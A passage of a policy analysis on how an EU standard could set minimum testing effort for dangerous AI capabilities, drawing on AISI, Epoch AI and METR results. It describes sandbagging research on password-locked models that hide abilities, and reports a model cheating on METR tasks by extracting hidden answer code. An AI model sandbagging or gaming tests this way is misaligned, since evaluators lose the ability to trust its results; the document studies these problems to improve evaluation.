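Chances of success also vary widely between tasks. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents a test from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The test has 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model must prove or disprove each one in a form that software can check. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of them in the official run. Epoch AI then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three each. It failed all 172 attempts at the remaining problems.

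The draft counts attempts per task, because a clause that required 300 attempts in total would let a provider make only three attempts at each of a hundred tasks. Pooling those 172 failures would give an upper bound of about 1.7% under the 3/n rule, but only for the average success rate over 63 problems, each of which got about three attempts. Three failures on a single problem are consistent with a success rate of up to 63% on that problem, and the model did solve two problems exactly once in three tries.

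Three hundred long attempts per task would far exceed current practice, even at a specialised institute. In its simulated network attacks, AISI gave several recent models an average of 15 runs of up to 10 million tokens and five runs of up to 100 million. If all five long runs failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

### Computing per attempt

A minimum number of tokens prevents a provider from ending each attempt after a few steps. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes AISI's work with the security company Irregular, shows why this matters for hacking. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

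A low token limit mostly hides success on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, that length was roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One simulated attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, testers would have recorded only failures, however many times they repeated the test.

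Other subjects need very different token limits. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from one million to 10 million tokens raised scores on difficult mathematics by about 12 percentage points, although they used only 12 problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. A single limit for all dangerous capabilities would therefore be too low for some tests and wasteful for others.

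A provider could comply with item 2 and still get little from the tokens. A model can stop too early, or lose its record of earlier steps if the scaffold does not summarise them once the conversation exceeds the model's memory. The effective size of the budget also depends on which tokens count. McFadyen and colleagues count everything the model reads and writes, while Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a limit of one million output tokens for each of four runs per problem. A model that rereads long notes at every step can use up the first kind of budget while writing very little.

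The clause also has to fix attempts and tokens separately, because if it set only a total, each provider could choose the split that suited it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter ones that used the same total. The shorter runs raised success on a broad exam of expert knowledge from 42% to 61%, but made little difference in mathematics, where three of the newest models did worse with the split. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) covers four agent systems with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All of them kept improving, but at the largest budgets they improved more slowly than they would have with additional independent attempts.

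### Expert hours and fine-tuning

A minimum number of expert hours would ensure that someone looks at the failures and tries to fix their causes. But a team could log 160 hours with little result, by spending them in meetings or repairing software that has nothing to do with the model's ability. Item 3 would also be among the hardest to get cited, given the Commission's checklist.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the methods testers are allowed to use can matter more than how long they have. One team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. A second team of three or four people had to identify these two. With 160 person-hours for prompts, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity, it classified only one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, with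 permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

That still looks like a poor result, but training was better at restoring performance than at identifying which models had been weakened. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration brought out the full hidden ability of both weakened models. The second team missed one of them because it ran out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. When the researchers later did this training, the model's score on the task it had been deliberately failing rose by 35 percentage points.

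The training data made a large difference. Demonstrations of other tasks did not help the model that underperformed on only one kind of task, and training the models not to refuse did not help either. A provider could therefore fine-tune five times on irrelevant examples and find nothing. The draft requires demonstrations of "similar tasks" to prevent this, but the provider would probably decide what is similar.

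Fine-tuning can teach a model the answers if the training examples are too close to the test. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, most models won nearly every game of noughts and crosses after training, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves. Ordinary models with no hidden abilities also gained up to 10 points on some other tests. A score after fine-tuning therefore reflects both what the model could already do and what it can quickly learn. This hardly matters for a model whose weights are public, since misusers can train it too. A provider that lets nobody else fine-tune its model could more fairly object that the score overstates what misusers could do with it.

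Results from newer experiments conflict on how reliable fine-tuning is. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of two password-locked models gave average accuracies between 18% and 39%, depending on the model and the type of training. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead gave 51% and 58%. Full fine-tuning of one model averaged 28% over five trials, with a spread of about 17 points either way. By contrast, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which covers eleven locked models, rates fine-tuning as the most reliable method that changes a model's weights, although another technique matched it.

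These results support doing several fine-tuning runs rather than one and using whichever version performs best, but they don't show that five runs are enough. Researchers had locked all these models on purpose, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than one that learned to hide its ability in some other way.

### Scaffolding, access and what counts as success

Recent evidence on scaffolding comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the foundation that runs the test, reports results for the same model in two harnesses, or scaffolds. In the foundation's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features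 to preserve the model's reasoning between steps and condense long conversations, and the model's best score there was 99.9%.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

The model scored far higher with the better scaffold and reasoning set to "none" than with the other scaffold and reasoning set to maximum. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The games don't test a dangerous capability, and other tasks may depend less on memory between steps. Still, a safety test that uses the weaker scaffold could miss much of what the same model could do for customers with a better one.

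A named reference scaffold makes results comparable, but a provider whose model works poorly with it can meet the requirement and still get a low score. If a clause required only the provider's best scaffold, readers could not compare models, and an inspector would struggle to prove that a better one existed. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same mistake. The draft therefore requires both kinds of scaffold, and ARC Prize now reports both, with labels.

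Item 6, on access, deals with refusals. If a model declines to attempt a hacking task, the test shows only that it refused, and somebody may later find a way round the refusal. External testers can get suitable access. For example, OpenAI gave METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, along with the model's unedited reasoning.

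A provider could satisfy the draft's wording with a special version that never refuses but is less capable. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training against refusals nearly eliminated them, but performance on other tests generally fell. The clause could guard against this by requiring the special version to do as well as the public one on harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

The draft also doesn't define success. METR ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust. The problem would be worse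 in a hacking test, since breaking into the test software may itself demonstrate the skill being tested. The clause should require the provider to define success before testing and to report separately any successes achieved by breaking the rules.

### Choosing the unit of effort

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Anyone can check the amount from a log | Models differ in how much they achieve per token |
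| Money | Easy to compare with what an attacker could afford | Depends on prices and can reward inefficient tests |
| Expert time | Pays for new ideas as well as repetition | Hours differ greatly in quality |
| Effort until gains level off | Adapts to the model and the task | Nobody knows the cost in advance, and a pause in progress can look like the end of it |

Epoch AI sets the budget for its Erdős problems in money, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, applies the same budget to every model, which makes the comparison easy to understand. The limit also determined much of the result. The official run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two problems, while all attempts together cost more than $220,000 and solved five. Every recorded solution to the three additional problems exceeded the $300 limit, costing between $363 and $1,384.

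A clause that sets a limit in money would have to refer to public prices, because a developer that runs its own model could charge itself almost anything. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Epoch AI measures spending at standard prices and recalculates it afterwards if a model's prices were not public at the time of the test.

Spending is a poor way to set a minimum for testing. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, the best score in the weaker scaffold cost about $26,000 and the best score in the stronger one about $19,000. A clause that required at least $25,000 of testing would accept the first and reject the second, although the second revealed far more. Tokens have a similar problem, since the stronger scaffold used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both solved. But a token limit doesn't depend on prices, so it seems the better choice for a minimum per attempt.

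Irregular has also proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI describes this cost as high when the token limit is very low, falling as more attempts succeed, and rising again when extra tokens only prolong hopeless runs. Testers get the most for their money at the lowest point. That point is less suitable as a place to stop a safety test, because a determined attacker may spend well beyond it. The measure gives no guidance if the model never succeeds.

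### When testers may stop

Item 7 is meant to avoid an arbitrary limit by requiring the provider to keep testing until more computing no longer helps. AISI is developing a similar idea, the "minimum informative budget", by checking whether harder tasks still become solvable as the budget grows.

The draft's figure of 0.3 percentage points comes from a measure used by McFadyen and colleagues. They subtract the success rate at half the token limit from the rate at the full limit, then divide by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.30) to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak if this gain is below one percentage point, which corresponds to about 0.3 points per doubling. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's set of 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The minimum in item 2 would therefore have been too low for all of them, and item 7 would have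 required their providers to continue testing.

McFadyen and colleagues use the measure only to describe curves, and it would make a rather unstable legal threshold. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, or 355 in total, one additional success adds 0.28 percentage points. The provider could stop if a doubling produced one more success, but would have to continue if it produced two. A usable rule would need more attempts, or would need to require two or three small gains in a row.

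A flat curve can also mislead. A provider that tested a model on "The Last Ones" at 10 million and then 20 million tokens would have seen no completed attack at either budget, and could have stopped before reaching 30 million, when completion became possible. AISI reduces this risk by dividing the exercise into 32 steps, so testers can see progress before the model finishes.

Fresh attempts may still help after more tokens stop helping. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but when McFadyen and colleagues split the full budget into ten separate attempts, the share of tasks with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. A provider following Item 7 would have missed this gain. The provider should also have to check that other changes, such as a new scaffold or fresh attempts, no longer help.

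Even with these repairs, the provider still runs the test that determines when it may stop, and performance will level off sooner with a poor scaffold than with a good one. The minimum amounts in items 1 to 4 limit how much the provider can gain by using a poor scaffold.

### What the provider must report

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists details that can affect a score, including how testers allocated computing power, how they combined several answers, when they stopped, and whether another model judged the results. AISI also wants evaluators to disclose limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a restricted test.

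A full record would let an inspector repeat some of the attempts and would expose some of the shortcuts above, such as a fine-tuning run on irrelevant examples. But a provider could bury the one important success in thousands of pages. The clause could require a short statement for each task in a fixed form, for example "no success in 300 attempts, so the success rate may be as high as 1% under these conditions". This would be more accurate than "the model cannot do this" and harder for a company to exaggerate in its publicity.

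For an external test under the clause, the evaluator should also be able to send its full findings to the AI Office without the provider's approval. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to concern only confidential information and did not change its conclusions, but it notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public material.

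### The case for and against fixed numbers

Fixed numbers make results comparable but sometimes make tests less thorough. AISI uses a limit of 2.5 million tokens when it measures trends in hacking ability, and acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate the length of task they can handle. A regulator could accept the same compromise for comparing models but would need a deeper test to decide whether one is safe to release. Item 8 requires the success rate at each level of computing, which could serve both purposes.

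A minimum would also raise the standard for developers that test very little. Three hundred mediocre attempts per task would be an improvement for the five companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison that reported no elicitation measures, if they do no more than they report.

The argument from legal certainty is somewhat limited. A number in the standard would prevent providers from claiming the presumption after a single attempt, but lawyers could still argue over whether attempts were "independent", which tasks are "similar" and which scaffold was the "best available". A provider that wanted complete certainty would prefer a clause containing only numbers, but that kind of clause is also the easiest to satisfy without real effort.

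The most serious objection is still that developers will treat the minimum as a maximum. Item 7 partly answers this, because a developer whose model is still improving has to allow more tokens per attempt, but it doesn't require more than 300 attempts. The fixed statement of the upper bound might help, since a developer that made 3,000 attempts without a success could report an upper bound of 0.1%, while a competitor that stopped at 300 could report only 1%. It is uncertain whether customers or regulators would reward the difference.

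Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for everyone else. Making 300 attempts at each of 71 tasks, at $10 per attempt, would cost about $213,000 in one scaffold and twice that in two. The total could be higher, because failed attempts often use the whole token limit and the estimate excludes the cost of experts and fine-tuning. A company that trains frontier models can afford this. The draft would not apply to a small firm that sells a recruitment tool, which could not afford it.

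The draft would make the weakest, and so least dangerous, models the most expensive to test, because item 1 requires 300 attempts only at tasks the model fails. A model that completes 60 of the 71 tasks needs the full number for 11, while one that completes none needs it for all 71. The code of practice avoids this problem by allowing simpler methods if they can conclusively rule out a risk. A standard could similarly require the full 300 attempts only at the easiest tasks the model failed, since a model that cannot do those is unlikely to manage the hardest.

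The last objection is that no single number suits every risk, and the evidence supports it. For example, the value of repetition depends on feedback. On the exam of expert knowledge, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, but only nine when they did not. Grading also takes more work for some risks, because software can check 300 hacking attempts overnight but specialists may have to read each biological answer.

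A committee could set a tolerable success rate for each risk, a threshold that Article 9 leaves to the provider, and derive the number of attempts from that rate. For biological tests, it might accept far fewer attempts but ask for more expert hours and fine-tuning.

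## Whether a fixed test would keep up

The figures in the illustrative clause, such as 300 attempts, 50 million tokens and five rounds of fine-tuning, reflect tests from 2025 and 2026. A committee would have to choose such figures years before many providers relied on them. In the meantime, models could become stronger, testers could find better ways to bring out a given model's abilities, and computing could become cheaper. These changes affect different parts of the clause, so growth in model ability alone is a poor guide to when it needs replacing.

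### Stronger models

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks the best models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI does not know whether a new, faster trend has begun.

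The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. It is less certain for long tasks, because AISI has only six that take eight hours or more, and few human timings for them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study by the safety research firm Lyptus Research. That study involved ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

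Stronger models mainly make the exercises obsolete. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks cannot measure how much more it can do. A standard that named a fixed set of exercises would eventually have the same problem.

A model can also improve without getting a new name. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A clause that required new tests only for newly named models would not have covered this version.

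### Better elicitation of the same model

Elicitation has no comparable doubling time, because improvements arrive unevenly. A change of scaffold alone produced GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3, for example.

The value of a larger token limit also changed quite suddenly. According to AISI, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests until late 2025, because many models soon got stuck. Models released since November 2025 can productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If a committee had set a token limit in mid-2025, on the best evidence then available, that limit would have been outdated within months.

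Methods of fine-tuning have changed as well. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever leads to success. The model could browse the web during the biology training, and it practised hacking on security puzzles. Item 4 of the illustrative clause is arguably out of date already, because it requires only fine-tuning on correct demonstrations, and a provider could comply without trying reinforcement learning.

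### Cheaper computing

Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell, using data up to early 2025. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. On data from January 2024 onwards, the median was 200. These figures exclude reasoning models, which generate many more tokens before they answer.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) included reasoning models and counted the tokens they used. It found that prices fell more slowly, by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It attributes a factor of about 3 to more efficient algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of only about 1.3 to cheaper hardware. Competition between sellers probably explains some of the rest.

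Falling prices matter most for the number of attempts. Suppose an attempt costs $10, so 300 attempts cost $3,000. If the price of the same ability fell fivefold every year for 41 months, an attacker could buy about 73,000 attempts for $3,000 (300 × 5^(41/12)). If all 300 of a provider's test attempts had failed, that result would still support the conclusion that the success rate is below about 1%. But if the true rate were 0.1%, an attacker with $3,000 could expect about 73 successes, compared with an average of 0.3 at the original price.

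This can happen even if the tested model's price stays the same, because an attacker can switch to a cheaper model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models perform about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

### What 41 months of growth would mean

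EN 18286 took 41 months from request to citation. In that time, a quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(41/d).

| Estimate for hacking tasks | Doubling time | Growth in 41 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 9.8 months | About 18 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | About 35 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | About 150 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | About 420 times |

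The 35-fold and 420-fold increases in the table are in the length of the tasks that models can complete, not in the effort needed to test them. They therefore do not measure how out of date a clause on testing would be when it took effect. A model that can complete tasks 35 times as long does not need 35 times as many test attempts. It may need fewer than a weaker model, because the illustrative clause requires 300 attempts only at tasks that the model fails.

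The 41 months are also the wrong period for judging how old the figures get. A committee can settle its figures after the day of the request and can still change them after the enquiry, but the figures continue to age after citation. CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard within five years of publishing it, and a review can confirm the old text. If a review began after five years and the new edition took another 41 months, the published figures would be more than eight years old when they were replaced.

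The growth rates are too uncertain to correct for. AISI's two estimates are three months apart, and their results in the table differ by a factor of 12. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. If that length grew 420-fold, it would reach 112 hours, more than nine times the length of the longest task in AISI's set.

### Budgets in money and in tokens

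AISI also compared the cost of running the same simulated attack with different models, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. A run cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, $85 would buy about 185 million tokens with GLM-5.2 and about 7 billion with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A budget set in money buys more testing as prices fall, without anyone having to amend the standard. It also tracks what an attacker with a fixed amount of money could do. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models are larger and reason for longer. A fixed sum would therefore pay for increasingly deep tests of abilities that are already common, but possibly for shallower tests of the newest models, which Article 55 is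 mainly about.

A budget set in tokens becomes cheaper to meet over time, and each token from a better model usually achieves more. The budget still goes out of date when models become able to use longer runs, as they did in late 2025. A clause could require the larger of a token budget and a spending budget, but for a very cheap model this might mean billions of wasted tokens, so the clause would need a rule on when testers may stop.

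### Fixing the procedure or requiring the state of the art

One remedy, which Bisconti and Galisai favour, is to standardise how testers arrive at a number instead of the number itself. They suggest that standards could require collections of simulated attacks, updated periodically to cover new threats, and a rule fixed in advance for which system changes trigger a new evaluation. General standards would contain the methods, and separate profiles for each sector would contain the thresholds.

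The Commission's assessment criteria leave some room for tests that are not fixed. CEN-CENELEC's *Checklist for standards in response to a standardization request*, which the Commission also uses, allows conditional choices if there is a "clear, objective and reproducible criterion" for each. A requirement to make enough attempts to show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below a stated threshold would probably qualify. A requirement to continue until further effort stops helping is less likely to qualify, because two teams with different scaffolds would stop at different points.

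Procedures go out of date too, although more slowly. The stopping rule in the illustrative clause doubles the tokens per attempt because AISI found large gains from using more tokens. If the next gains came from many copies of a model working together, a provider could follow the rule exactly and miss them.

Another remedy is to require "state-of-the-art elicitation" and leave the details open, as the code of practice does. Such a clause would always be current, but it would add very little to the Act, which already refers to the state of the art in Articles 8 and 55. Under the checklist, drafters should also not repeat legal requirements unsuitably. Providers and authorities would still argue about what counts as state of the art, as they would without a standard.

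The JRC wants standards to be both "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" and aligned with the state of the art, and notes that AI techniques often move from laboratories into products very quickly. A standard can be both when a committee publishes it, but a prescriptive standard falls further behind the state of the art with each new method unless someone revises it.

### Documents that change after citation

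Standards often leave test methods to other documents. A dated reference names one edition, and later editions have no effect until someone amends the standard. An undated reference always means the latest edition. If a cited AI standard contained an undated reference to a list of elicitation methods, the list's maintainers could update the test without amending the standard.

The rules strongly favour dated references. CENELEC's *Drafting EN IEC standards for citation in the OJEU* states that normative references, the ones users must follow, "shall be dated, active and published". The CEN-CENELEC checklist is slightly more flexible and accepts specific undated references with an acceptable justification. But a footnote covers drafts that an assessor has approved conditionally because of problems with dates. If the final text of such a draft still has undated references in clauses with legal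 effect, the verdict becomes "lack of compliance". According to CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, a standard with that verdict probably cannot be cited without changes, although the Commission can sometimes cite it with a notice.

An undated reference is therefore not strictly forbidden, but a committee would need a good reason for one, and the speed of AI research might qualify. The European Commission's *OJEU Citation EC Checklist* (2016) requires the Commission to verify which legal requirements a standard covers before publishing the standard's reference. If the test later changed, the presumption would rest on a method the Commission had never assessed, which is a legal problem. In the Irish case on crushed stone, the Court of Justice treated a cited standard as part of EU law partly because the Commission controlled the process and published the reference. That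 reasoning would apply poorly to a list that a private group could change at any time.

Dated references can keep outdated tests in force, as the trade association Glass for Europe illustrates with laminated glass. The product standard EN 14449:2005 refers to the 1998 edition of EN ISO 12543. A revised edition appeared in 2011, but nobody had updated and cited a new version of the product standard, so market surveillance authorities and customers could not demand tests under the 2011 edition. If the same happened with AI, an authority could know of a better elicitation method but be unable to insist on it.

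Construction is not a perfect guide, because the checklist does not apply to that sector and many of its glass standards use undated references. Dated and undated references evidently cause enough difficulty there to need their own guidance. GNB-CPR, the group that coordinates notified bodies for construction products, wrote a position paper on them, *Dated and undated references to supporting standards* (2022).

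EUCC, the cybersecurity certification scheme, avoids the legal problem by having the Commission amend a binding annex whenever laboratories must apply a new document. The nearest equivalent for harmonised standards would be a short, separate standard on elicitation methods. The main standard would refer to a dated edition, and each new edition would go through the Commission. This would suit the programme's structure, since CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as part of a suite of related standards. The checklist requires references to be publicly available, so the separate standard could not contain a confidential catalogue of working jailbreaks.

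### Short revisions and expiry dates

A separate document helps only if someone revises it often. Only about three of EN 18286's 41 months came after its adoption, so faster citation alone would save little time. Revising a few figures should take far less time than writing a whole standard, but the national bodies would still need to comment, and unpaid experts would have to return to the subject every year or two. Small organisations would find this hardest. The reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 aims for an average of four years per standard, long enough for six doublings at AISI's slower rate.

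Industry puts more of the blame for delays on the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) complains of stringent timelines, detailed work programmes and frequent refusals, and argues that European changes to international standards cause further delay. The three months for EN 18286 do not fit this complaint well, though the Commission's reviews of earlier drafts may have slowed the work before adoption. Stringent timelines are also a risk for annual revisions, because experts under pressure may copy last year's figures without examining them.

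The checklist makes it easier to raise a figure than to lower one. A revised standard must reduce risk at least as much as the previous edition, or the committee has to justify the difference. Suppose a new fine-tuning method made 100 attempts as informative as 300. The committee could lower the number, but it would have to show that the new test was equally good. That requirement seems reasonable and would help protect against pressure to weaken the test.

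The standard could set an expiry date for its figures, so that they apply only to tests that begin before, say, January 2029. For later tests, following them would no longer earn the presumption of conformity for the amount of testing. The deadline would give the committee a reason to update the figures, but anyone who dislikes the minimum would have a reason to delay replacing it until it lapses.

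A schedule of increases would avoid that problem. The standard could require 50 million tokens per attempt for tests that begin in 2027, 100 million in 2028 and 200 million in 2029. The schedule would be in the text that the Commission assesses, so it would need no undated reference, and providers could plan their costs. It could still be wrong, as AISI's change from 8 months to 4.7 suggests. It also works only for quantities, because a schedule cannot specify scaffolds that have not yet been invented.

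### What providers need to know, and when

All these remedies keep the test current but make the requirement somewhat less certain. If a clause fixes 300 attempts and 50 million tokens, a provider knows exactly which figures to meet, but by 2030 serious evaluators may have stopped using that test. A clause that updates automatically may keep the test useful, but the provider cannot be sure what the clause will require.

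That uncertainty may be about what the rule requires today or what it will require next year. A phrase such as "state of the art" leaves both questions open, while a separate document with numbered editions leaves only the second open, as long as the standard specifies which edition applies. For example, a provider might begin testing in March, see a new edition appear in April and release its model in June. The standard could prevent doubt about which edition applies by specifying the one in force when testing began.

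The provider would still not know what tests will cost for a model it plans to release in two years. This is a burden, particularly for a small company, but businesses face it whenever a law may change. For the presumption of conformity to work, a provider only has to know what was required when it tested its model. Regular dated editions therefore seem a better compromise than a permanent number or an open-ended reference to the state of the art, if the standards bodies can produce them on time.

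The Commission's decision to wait does not remove the problem for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi notes that technological advances could make the later standards less relevant, and models will presumably still be changing in 2030.

### An outdated minimum or none

A standard with an old figure may still be better than no standard. Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that AI evaluation is immature and that models change often, but they consider standards necessary. Without them, they argue, every provider would have to invent its own proof and every assessor would have to judge it from scratch.

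An outdated minimum also remains useful for detecting very strong models. Mythos Preview completed the longest tasks within AISI's low limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 reached a 100% success rate on five of the six under the same limit, and on the sixth only when AISI removed it. An old test would therefore still have shown that both models were very strong, though it would have understated what GPT-5.5 could do. The danger is greater with a model that fails the old test completely but would succeed with more tokens or a better scaffold, because its provider could report a reassuring result with legal backing.

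The old minimum is therefore almost certainly an improvement for a provider with no other testing duty, but for a signatory of the code it could replace a more demanding one.

The drafters could reduce this risk by limiting what the clause covers. Annex Z, which maps the standard to the law, could state that the figures are a minimum and that meeting them does not establish sufficient testing for every model. An authority could then still demand deeper tests when methods improve. Providers would object, with some justification, that they had met every figure in the standard and still did not know whether they had tested enough.
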